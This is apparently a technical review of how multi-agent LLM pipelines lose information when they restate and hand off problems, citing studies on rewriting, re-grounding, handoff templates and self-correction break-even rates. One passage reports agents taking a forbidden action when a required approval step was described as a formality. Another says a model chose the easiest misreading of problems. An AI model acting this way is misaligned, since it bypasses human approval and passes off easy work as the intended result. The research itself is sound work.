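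GPT-4o-mini answered one question correctly but failed after Typed Reformulation rewrote it. The original asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite asked for an evaluation of policy instead and added details to the scenario. The added details seem to break the study's own rule against new conditions, so the audit may have missed some rewrites that broke the rules.

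### Choosing when to rewrite

A usable restater has to choose a wording before it is clear which one will work. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the analysis set to record which kind of rewrite had helped each type of problem, and gave that record to GPT-4o. For each new problem, GPT-4o picked a rewrite, or kept the original if its confidence was low or the statement was already short and explicit. A filter then checked each chosen rewrite and replaced any that failed with the original.

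The team compared this learned rule with two alternatives. In "blind" rewriting, they gave GPT-4o the three kinds of rewrite but no record of what had worked. In random rewriting, they chose the problems and the rewrites at random, in similar proportions, and checked them with the same filter.

| Method | Problems rewritten | Change on those problems (points) | Accuracy on all 1,064 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
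| Always the original | 0 | – | 61.7 |
| Blind | 208 | −5.6 | 60.0 |
| Random | 193 | +0.8 | 61.4 |
| Learned rule | 199 | +11.0 | 63.8 |

The learned rule produced an average gain of 11.0 points on the problems it rewrote, but only about two points across all problems, because it left more than 80% of them unchanged. The two Llama models raised the 11.0-point average with gains of 31.2 and 17.1 points, while the other six models gained an average of 6.6. Across all problems, the gain was 3.0 points in logic, 0.5 in mathematics and close to zero in programming.

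Blind rewriting is the closest of the three methods to an ordinary restater, which follows a general prompt and its own judgement. It lowered accuracy for all eight models on the problems it rewrote and turned 13.0% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 1.3% for the learned rule. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's figures for Llama-3.1-8B are inconsistent. The paper reports a loss of one point on the rewritten fifth of the problems, which is too small to explain the 6.7-point loss it reports over the whole set.

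For technical problems that are already clear, these results support keeping the original wording. A restater is more useful when the source is a long story, a forum post or a passage that depends on its context. The test problems came from the same eight benchmarks as the analysis set, so a team working with other material would need to learn its own rule.

### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

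Misreading a problem has the same effect as restating it badly, and it can happen in a pipeline without a restater. The largest documented case involves Google DeepMind's Aletheia. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open.

Aletheia returned 212 solutions that its verifier considered potentially correct. Mathematicians marked 12 of them as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

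- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 (31.5%) were technically correct under some reading of the problem.
- Only 13 of those 63 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős had intended.

Nine of those 13 had solutions in the existing literature, and four appeared to be new. The other 50 technically correct solutions, about four in five of the 63, answered the wrong question, often a trivial one.

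Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. The database explains its conventions, but the team had not included them in the prompts, so Aletheia confused different meanings of the same word, such as two kinds of "convolution" (ways of combining two functions) or two kinds of "completeness". Copying the relevant definitions into each prompt could have prevented much of this confusion.

In their paper on Aletheia itself, Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to choose whichever reading of a problem is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody could have meant it. A verifier can make this worse. If a hard problem has an easy misreading, a solver is more likely to find a valid proof for the misreading, and a verifier that accepts the same reading will pass it. Misread problems then make up a larger share of the approved solutions than of the original list.

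The 68.5% error rate comes from a model that the team followed with a stronger one a month later, so it is weak evidence about current systems. A more capable solver makes fewer mathematical errors, but it still needs an accurate statement of the problem.

Some of the statements were faulty before Aletheia received them. The database copied Erdős Problem 75 accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two other papers. Comparing a restatement with the database could not reveal this kind of error.

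### Erdős Problem 728 and the limits of formal proof

Problem 728 had a similar defect, and it shows why even a computer-checked proof can leave the intended question open. The problem concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For given positive constants ε and C, it asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

and

a + b > n + C log n

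Taken literally, the problem is trivial. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is a solution for any large enough n. Both products in the first condition are then n! × n!, so one divides the other. Also, a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n when n is large enough. With C = 1 and n = 10, for example, the excess is 10 and only has to be greater than about 2.3.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in the formal language Lean, identifies two conditions the source left out: ε should be small, and the excess should have an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ is any constant larger than C. The difficulty is finding numbers whose excess falls within that narrow range.

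On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős Problem #728, whose statement was vague. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had formalized it in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that the proof settled one version of the problem, and that contributors to the database's forum concluded it was only a partial result. Once they had agreed on what Erdős probably meant, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version. Aristotle produced a formal proof of it on 6 January.

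Lean could not show which of the two versions Erdős had meant. People had to decide that from the problem's history and purpose. For the same reason, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* check the statement by hand whenever someone proves one of its open conjectures.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of machine-written formal statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. One of its examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A formal version is false unless it adds that the set is not empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.

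An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for an easier result.

The maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. They trace 252 (87%) to the translation into Lean, 23 to conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 to errors in the source text. Defective sources such as Problem 728 are therefore rare in this collection. The most common error, found in 140 statements, was misrepresenting something in the text, for example by omitting a condition. Carefully comparing the statement with the original can catch many of these errors.

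### Checking a restatement

The following procedure compares a restatement with the original before the solver sees it. Suppose a restater rewrites the heater problem like this:

*A heater rated 1.5 kW at 115 V runs on 230 V. Its resistance is constant. How many minutes does it take to heat 2.0 kg of water from 20 to 80 °C? Use c = 4186 J/(kg K).*

The restater has swapped the voltages, although the restatement reads well and includes all seven numbers. The swap makes the power 6,000 W instead of 375 W, so a solver that makes no mistakes will return 1.4 minutes, a sixteenth of the correct time.

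1. **List the contents of the original.** The list should cover every quantity with its unit and role, every relation and assumption, and the form of answer requested. The agent that makes the list should not see the restatement, which might influence what it notices. Terms with several meanings need their definitions on the list too, as the Erdős problems show.

2. **Compare the numbers with a program.** *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a simple version of this check: a paraphrase must contain exactly the same numbers as the original, or the model writes another. The check costs almost nothing and would catch a missing 115 V. It also raises false alarms. In an audit of 400 paraphrases, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* found 13 whose numbers differed from the original, and all 13 expressed equivalent quantities, such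 as "10 years" for "a decade". The swapped voltages pass this check, because it ignores what each number describes.

3. **Tick off each item on the list.** A model or a person now looks for each item in the restatement and marks it as present, changed or missing.

| Item in the original | In the restatement |
|---|---|
| The heater's rating is 1.5 kW at 230 V | Changed: 1.5 kW at 115 V |
| The supply is 115 V | Changed: 230 V |
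| The water has a mass of 2.0 kg | Present |
| The temperature rises from 20 to 80 °C | Present |
| The specific heat is 4186 J/(kg K) | Present |
| The resistance is constant | Present |
| No heat escapes | Missing |
| The answer is a time, in any unit | Changed: minutes only |

The check should also run from the restatement back to the original, to find additions and leaked results. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses this kind of two-way comparison, clause by clause, for statements about programs.

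One reason to check item by item is that looser checks have missed errors. *FormInv* (2026) found faults in four of 40 groups of machine-written paraphrases that a model had already screened for plausibility. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. Such errors can be tiny. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions a formal version of another Erdős problem that required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0.

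4. **Have a second agent reconstruct the original.** This agent receives only the restatement and writes out the full problem it believes the restatement came from. Another call, or a person, compares the result with the original. Here the reconstruction would probably repeat the swapped voltages, and the comparison would expose them. It might not expose the missing assumption about heat loss, because textbook problems so often include it that the second agent may add it unprompted. The prompt should therefore forbid the agent to supply anything the restatement lacks.

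The evidence for this check is mixed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translated rules into formal language, back into English and into formal language again. Rules whose two formal versions disagreed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as the rest, so a mismatch is a useful warning. A match is weaker evidence because, as *FormalRx* (2026) notes, the translation back can hide errors, and such checks often miss them. In a test that *claimcheck* (2026) cites, reconstruction scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, while the competing method scored 0.85.

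5. **Repair the restatement or return to the original.** The restater gets the list of differences and a fixed number of further tries. If it still fails, the solver should receive the original wording, as it did under Zhang and colleagues' learned rule.

These studies tested the checks separately and mostly on mathematical or program statements, so nobody yet knows what share of faulty restatements the whole procedure would catch in physics or engineering. A team can measure this by planting known errors, such as a swapped pair of values or a deleted assumption, and counting how many each check finds.

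## Handing the problem from one stage to the next

A restatement can be accurate in every line and still omit something the solver needs. Under a strict handoff, the solver cannot look it up. Bu and colleagues measured the loss this causes when they planted no errors and each stage followed its prompt.

They call the cost the decomposition tax:

tax = accuracy with the original problem visible at every stage − accuracy with strict handoffs

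Everything else is the same in both versions, including the problems, the model, the stages, their prompts and the maximum length of each response. On a set of 200 problems, a tax of 10 points means that the pipeline solved a net 20 more problems when every stage was re-grounded.

### How much accuracy the pipelines lost

The study covers 21 open-weight models from nine organisations, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The problems come from GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 200 problems in each test. The main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, a later one writes out the arithmetic to be done, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

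The largest loss came from gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The table compares it with the three newest models in the study, on the same benchmark and pipeline.

| Model | Single call (%) | Strict handoffs (%) | Original visible at every stage (%) | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5 | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5 | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 |
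| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 |

With strict handoffs, gemma-3-12B scored 64.5 points lower than with a single call. Re-grounding recovered 40.5 of those points, or 63%. The median recovery was also 63% across the 322 comparisons in which a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points.

The rest of the gap comes from splitting the work, and supplying the original problem does not close it. In the main pipeline, the re-grounded version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons and scored 12 points lower on average. The true gap may be wider, because some single calls hit the length limit before finishing. Re-grounding therefore improves a pipeline but does not justify building one where a single call would do.

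The loss is common as well as large. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline at the standard length limit, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. (The remaining model, OLMo-2-13B, has too short a context window for the same length limit.)

### How one instruction changes the loss

Bu and colleagues next varied the instruction to one stage of a three-stage pipeline and kept all other wording the same. A "condensing" instruction required the stage to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". A "preserving" instruction also required "every relationship stated between them". They varied the format too, having the stage write either a structured list or a restatement in plain prose.

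For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in percentage points was:

| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Condensing | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Switching to a list and condensing do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Starting from preserving prose, the list adds 2.5 points and condensing adds 7.0, so the two together should give a tax of about 14, but the measured tax is 36.5. One explanation is that prose forces the writer to connect the quantities to form sentences, even when the instruction doesn't ask for it, while a list lets the writer leave the connections out. With 200 problems, the margin of error on each figure is about 5.5 points either way, so the order of the three smaller figures is uncertain.

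Here is what a condensing list could look like for the heater problem:

- 1.5 kW, 230 V, 115 V, 2.0 kg, 20 °C, 80 °C, 4186 J/(kg K)
- Asked: the time

All seven numbers are there, with correct units, but the list doesn't say which voltage belongs to the rating or that the resistance is constant. A solver could use the full 1,500 W and get 335 s, assume that power is proportional to voltage and get 670 s, or swap the voltages and get 84 s. The correct time is 1,340 s. Adding the relationships produces a list that a solver can use:

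- The heater delivers 1.5 kW when it runs on 230 V
- It now runs on 115 V, and its resistance is constant
- It heats 2.0 kg of water from 20 to 80 °C, and no heat escapes
- The specific heat of water is 4186 J/(kg K)
- Asked: the time this takes

When the stage had to write a list, adding the clause reduced the loss in accuracy for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, lost two points with or without it. The clause is only five words long and is the easiest fix in the study for a restater that has to produce a list.

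The word "numerical" probably causes some of the damage. Competition problems often depend on non-numerical details, such as a definition or the shape of a figure, which a model told to list numerical quantities may leave out. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from every prompt in the three-stage pipeline, the tax on a condensing list fell by 11.5 to 35 points for the seven models that had one. The same rewording did not help gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline, where its tax was 35.5 points with the mathematical wording and 45.0 with the general wording.

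### Ruling out extra length

Re-grounding makes the input longer, which might help regardless of the input's content. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave the later stages a placebo, a copy of the original problem with every word, or every word but one, replaced by a blank. The placebo kept the layout and word count, and added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did.

The placebo did not recover any accuracy, which fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on the three models tested. The team ran this control only on GSM-Hard, although the largest losses were on MATH-500.

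Incomplete copies of the problem did little better. The team had predicted that showing half of the problem would recover at least 30% of the loss, but it recovered almost nothing for any of the three models. Showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This makes sense when every condition matters, because a solver missing one may do no better than a solver missing several. A handoff should therefore include the whole problem, even if an excerpt would save space.

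Even with the placebo, the study does not show how re-grounding compares with other uses of the same computation, because it did not include a strict pipeline with the same number of extra tokens to spend on more reasoning or a second attempt. The extra reading was modest, though, as the re-grounded pipeline used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens in total.

### Which stage should see the original again

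If only one later stage can see the original problem, the obvious choice is the earliest, because everything after it depends on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where the first handoff preserved the relationships and the second, from the second stage to the third, dropped them. They showed the original to either the second stage, just before the loss, or the third, just after it.

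Re-grounding only the third stage, which comes after the loss, worked better than re-grounding only the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Re-grounding only the third stage raised it by 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the second lowered it by 2.5. Re-grounding only the second stage was worse than no re-grounding for all seven models on MATH-500, by between 0.5 and 7 points, and for three of the seven on GSM-Hard.

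The likely reason is that a stage told to condense will condense whatever it receives. If it is shown the original again, it condenses that too, and the next stage still gets a bare list. It is less clear why accuracy should fall.

In a solver–manager pipeline, the restater reads the original problem, so information can first be lost in its message to the solver. The solver is therefore the first stage that should also be given the original. The same argument applies to the grader, which otherwise judges an answer without having seen the original problem, although these experiments did not include a grader.

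### Failed predictions and limits

Bu and colleagues recorded their predictions in dated files before scoring them, and they report the ones that failed. The most important failure was a rule for predicting which stage needs the original. Under this rule, a stage suffers without the original if it may only write down expressions to compute, but not if it may reason the problem through again. The team sealed seven predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of these separated the rule from a simpler rival based only on whether the message condensed the problem. The rule's predictions failed in three of the four cases, and the fourth was void.

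One new pipeline produced results opposite to the rule. For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding gained 9 points at the stage that could only write expressions and 46 at the stage that was free to reason. Bu and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs at whichever stage does the main reasoning, but that stage was also the one free to reason, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

They had also expected the same causes to matter in newer models. In the older models, the tax depended mostly on the message, but in gemma-4-12B, the receiving stage's freedom to reason made a difference of about 14 points and the message only about one. The advice about where to re-ground still held for all three newer models.

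The team first registered a plan for a program that would read a pipeline's prompts and re-ground only selected stages, but the study later changed direction. A month after the experiments ended, the team withdrew the plan's seven main predictions without scoring them. Their own data contradict five of the seven. The largest losses are far too big to be explained by choosing among many tests, but smaller effects deserve more caution.

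A designer therefore has to measure which stage needs the original:

1. Run the pipeline with strict handoffs on problems with known answers.
2. Run it again with the original visible at every stage. The difference is the tax.
3. Re-ground one stage at a time and compare each result with the strict version.

Two hundred problems are enough to detect a loss of about six points. Smaller losses need a larger set.

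The figure of 40.5 points should not be taken as typical. Across the study's main tests, handoffs that condensed the problem lowered scores by an average of 15.2 points, and those that preserved it lowered them by 3.9. The models were small by current standards, the team wrote the pipelines by hand and kept most prompts fixed, and both benchmarks are mathematical. On LastLetter, a simple task that uses letters instead of numbers, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered two models. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 question-answering study of a model from Anthropic's Claude family, in which answering each sub-question in a separate context lowered the score by 3.8 points.

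Larger models still do worse when a summary replaces the full record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over another agent's unfinished work on 739 tasks. Each model received the most recent part of the earlier conversation, a structured summary of the same length, or the complete history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 44.7% of tasks with the recent part, 52.1% with the summary and 57.9% with the complete history. The order was the same for all six models, and the complete history beat the summary by 1.9 to 11 points. These were mostly record-keeping tasks rather than technical problems, and the complete history was longer than the summary.

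### When a short message works better

A full record can become so long that the model uses it badly. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested this with ledgers in which each transaction changes a running balance and some refer to amounts from up to twelve steps earlier. In one design, a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a short note for the next agent, containing the balance, any amounts on hold and the last twelve transactions. Both designs used gpt-oss-20b on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

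| Transactions | Single agent: correct final balance (%) | Agents with notes: correct final balance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The single agent made mistakes on 2.7% of steps while its conversation was under 2,000 tokens, and on about 71% once it passed 36,000. The notes lost little by comparison, partly because the task made clear what they had to contain.

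A typical exam question takes up a few hundred tokens, so attaching it to every message carries almost none of this risk. When the problem comes from a long paper, the restater can reduce the risk by copying only the passage that states the problem and every definition it relies on. Half-problems produce poor results, which is a reason to copy too much rather than too little.

Repeated summarising causes further losses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. By the end, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds.

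Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When each writer could also read the records of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered between 70% and 82% of the loss. Telling writers to record their evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured ledger changed little. In a pipeline that loops, the restater should therefore work from the original problem and the full record of attempts each time, instead of editing its last message.

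### Asking a question at the handoff

Another approach is to let an agent query a message before passing it on. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk to do this. They first had annotators examine the messages in 824 logs from multi-agent systems and sort the errors into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong value, unit or structure | 36.8 | Taking a quarter of a whole book instead of a quarter of what remains |
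| Data gap | The message omits a detail | 29.1 | Not saying what a program should do with empty input |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol changes its meaning | 27.3 | Subtracting 20 from Emma's total when the problem refers to Tank's |
| Capability gap | The message goes to an agent that cannot do the task | 6.8 | An "economist" agent, asked how much a tree has grown, answers "2 years" |

The heater's missing supply voltage is a data gap, and the swapped voltages are closest to referential drift. Bu and colleagues' condensing lists mainly create data gaps, because they omit relationships without stating anything false.

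AgentAsk places a small model, the clarifier, at each handoff. It reads the message along with the user's request or the current subtask, and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to ask. In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. One agent calculated Tuesday's reading as a quarter of all 120 pages and reported 50 pages left. The clarifier asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer to 60.

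Lin and colleagues trained the clarifier to imitate a stronger model's questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward questions that resolved the issue and penalise frequent questioning. They added the clarifier to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and tested the systems on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

| Clarifier | Average gain in accuracy (points) | Extra cost (%) | Extra time (%) |
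|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 0.8 to 1.1 | 14 to 19 | 14 to 23 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model | 3.3 to 3.5 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 19 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 4.4 to 4.7 | 18 to 44 | 21 to 40 |

The 4.69% gain in the paper's abstract comes from the GPT-5 clarifier, and the claim that delays stay below 10% does not hold on every benchmark. For a team that only prompts its existing model to ask questions, the GPT-4o-mini row is the best guide, and it suggests a gain of about one point. The GPT-4o-mini gains and the cost and time figures cover three of the four systems.

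The questions may also help because a strong clarifier can do some of the weaker agents' reasoning for them. The question about the book, for example, practically contains the correction. Lin and colleagues report that a single question settled 82.5% of data gaps but only 58.3% of referential drift. A case counted as settled if the clarifier did not need to ask again, so the new message could still be wrong. The comparison also did not test showing the receiving agent the original problem, which would need no extra calls. Re-grounding is the better first step, and questions are most useful when the original is incomplete and a person can answer them.

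### A template for the handoff message

The template below combines these findings, with the heater problem as an example.

| Field | Content for the heater problem |
|---|---|
| Original text | "A heater is rated 1.5 kW at 230 V but runs on 115 V. How long does it take to heat 2.0 kg of water from 20 to 80 °C if the heater's resistance is constant, no heat escapes, and the specific heat of water is c = 4186 J/(kg K)?" |
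| Quantities with units | Rated power 1.5 kW; rated voltage 230 V; supply voltage 115 V; mass of water 2.0 kg; starting temperature 20 °C; final temperature 80 °C; specific heat 4186 J/(kg K) |
| Relations | The heater delivers 1.5 kW at 230 V. It now runs on 115 V. All its heat goes into the water. |
| Assumptions | Stated: the resistance is constant; no heat escapes. Added by the restater: the specific heat is the same from 20 to 80 °C. |
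| Requested form of answer | A time, in any unit |

A program should copy the original problem text into its own field of the message, so that the restater cannot alter it. The message should also include an instruction for the solver to follow the original text wherever another field conflicts with it.

**Quantities with units.** Each number needs a label for its role. "Supply voltage 115 V" prevents the confusion that "115 V" invites.

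**Relations.** This field holds how the problem says the quantities are connected. It excludes steps of the solution, such as finding the heater's power at 115 V.

**Assumptions.** The restater should separate the information in the original problem from its own assumptions, because the next agent can easily miss that part of a message is a guess. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web and passes on its query, the results and an answer. The next agent cannot tell whether the first was unsure it had searched for the right thing.

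Conditions also need firm wording. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which an agent had to stop until someone gave approval. Some handoffs still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. Given 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, the next agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. It never chose that action after the team restored a full description of the condition, including an explicit instruction to stop. In the heater problem, "the resistance is constant" should not become "the resistance is probably about constant", because that change could lead the solver to model how resistance varies with temperature.

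**Requested form of answer.** This field comes last so that it is close to where the solver starts writing. In another test, Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b an instruction to end with a line in a set format, then up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, then an arithmetic problem. Its arithmetic was about as accurate with the longest text as with no extra text, but it left out the required line in 25.5% of its responses, compared with 0% without the extra text. A program that looks for that line would mark all of those responses wrong.

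Nobody has tested this template as a whole, and fixed fields are not always better than ordinary notes. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted programming agents and had others finish the work, always giving them the original task. The three successor models solved 50.8%, 43.6% and 44.8% of the tasks with structured notes, and 51.4%, 44.2% and 43.6% with free-form notes. When the solver has the original problem, the other fields may add little to its accuracy, but they still give the grader and any human reader something definite to check.

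A team can find out by giving the solver the original alone, the original with the other fields, and the other fields alone. If the solver scores the same on the first two versions, it does not need the restatement. If it scores much lower on the third than on the second, the fields are still missing something that the original contains.

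## How an error spreads and where to stop it

A handoff can contain the whole problem and still include a false statement. The final answer then depends on what each later stage does with its input. A stage can correct an error it receives (repair) or spoil something correct (harm). Its repair rate r is the share of wrong inputs that it corrects, and its harm rate h is the share of correct inputs that it spoils. If a share a of items is correct on entering a stage, the share that is correct on leaving is

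a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a restater handles 1,000 problems and 900 of its restatements are faithful, so a = 0.90. The solver fails on 10% of the faithful restatements (h = 0.10). It also reaches the right answer from 5% of the faulty ones (r = 0.05), for example by guessing a missing voltage. The share of correct answers is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.815

Next comes a grader that may rewrite the answer. It spoils 3% of the correct answers and repairs 30% of the wrong ones:

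0.815 × 0.97 + 0.185 × 0.30 = 0.846

The pipeline therefore returns 846 correct answers, 31 more than the solver alone.

A common shortcut is to multiply the reliabilities of the stages. Here that gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.786, which is six percentage points too low. Multiplying is accurate only if later stages cannot repair earlier errors. It treats every repair rate as zero, so each added stage can only lower the estimate, and adding a grader would never appear worthwhile.

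### The break-even point

A stage changes accuracy by (1 − a)r − ah, the share of items it repairs minus the share it spoils. Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

a* = r / (r + h)

For the grader above, a* = 0.30/0.33 ≈ 0.91. The grader raises the accuracy of a solver that is right less than 91% of the time and lowers the accuracy of a better one.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same rule in another form. For a stage to raise accuracy, its repair rate must exceed its harm rate multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers already correct. The multiplier is 3 when 75% of answers are already correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even a stage that repaired every error would lower accuracy if its harm rate were above 1/19, or about 5.3%. As *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) notes, the rule does not require the agents' mistakes to be independent,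 because it depends only on the answers before and after the stage. The rule does not cover a grader that only passes or fails answers, because such a grader doesn't change them.

Reitich tested two small models on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution as input.

| Model solving again | Correct alone | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct afterwards | Break-even point |
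|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 419 (83.8%) | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 337 (67.4%) | 59% |
| Mistral | 173 (34.6%) | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 426 (85.2%) | 93% |

Llama started above its break-even point and lost 16 points. Mistral started far below its own and gained 51.

Whether self-review helps can depend more on a model's starting accuracy than on its harm rate, the share of correct answers it spoils. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to review their own answers without new evidence. Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, and Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics, each repaired 35.0% of their errors. The larger model started at 89.3% accuracy and lost 1.1 points, though it spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers. The smaller one started at 17.4% and gained 25.5 points, despite spoiling 19.1%. Its starting score is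 surprisingly low for school mathematics, so some of the repairs may only have put an answer into a form the scoring program could read. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, found a similar pattern when two models exchanged their reasoning on quiz questions. Phi3-14B initially answered 60.3% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, and the exchange corrected 20 of its wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Gemma2-9B initially answered 90.8% of the networking questions correctly and had one fewer correct answer after the exchange.

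The pattern extends to stronger models. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) reports tests of repeated self-revision in which GPT-5 lost accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o3-mini gained 3.4. The models that avoided a loss had harm rates below 0.5%. When prompted to verify its answer before revising it, GPT-4o-mini had a harm rate of zero instead of 2% and gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2.

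### Noticing an error and correcting it

To repair a wrong answer, a stage has to treat it as doubtful and then find the right one. The repair rate r is the product of the success rates of these two steps, so a grader that detects 60% of wrong answers and correctly replaces half of those has r = 0.30.

The second step often fails. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied five models that either debated their answers with copies of themselves or reviewed them alone. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, the method and the benchmark. Models changed 1.3% to 21% of their answers during debate.

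Accuracy does not necessarily fall when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves it the same. GPT-4.1 changed 21% of its answers while debating competition problems, and 84% of the new answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. In a loop, each wasted change still uses a round.

Repeating the same review brings diminishing returns. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula for accuracy after t rounds. In the notation used here, it is

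a_t = a* − (1 − h − r)^t (a* − a_0)

where a_0 is the accuracy before the first round. The grader with h = 0.03 and r = 0.30 would raise 81.5% to 84.6% after one round, 86.7% after two and 89.6% after five, but never above 90.9%. Real gains probably level off sooner. The formula keeps both rates constant, while an actual grader tends to repair the easy errors first.

A stage's rates also depend on its input. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. In a separate test, Reitich measured the rates of two successive stages on one set of problems and used them to predict the final accuracy on another. Predictions based on a single pair of rates per stage were off by up to 12 points on some types of problem, and using separate rates for each type cut the largest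 error to about six. The formula is exact for past answers, which a team can compile from logs, but gives only an estimate for new ones.

### A planted error at the first stage

Fault injection measures repair directly by planting a known error and counting how often the later stages recover from it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), who also measured the harm from strict handoffs without a planted error, used this method in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Their pipeline has four stages, which extract the quantities, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. They use "re-derivability" to mean how much of its required input a stage can rebuild from the original problem.

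After the first stage, a program added a false intermediate step and an answer line with a wrong value. The team ran the same 120 GSM-Hard problems through four open models, with the original problem visible to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They also ran every version without these errors. The share of accuracy retained is a version's accuracy with the errors divided by its accuracy without them.

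| Model | Strict, no fault (%) | Strict, fault (%) | Re-grounded, no fault (%) | Re-grounded, fault (%) | Share retained, strict | Share retained, re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 57.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

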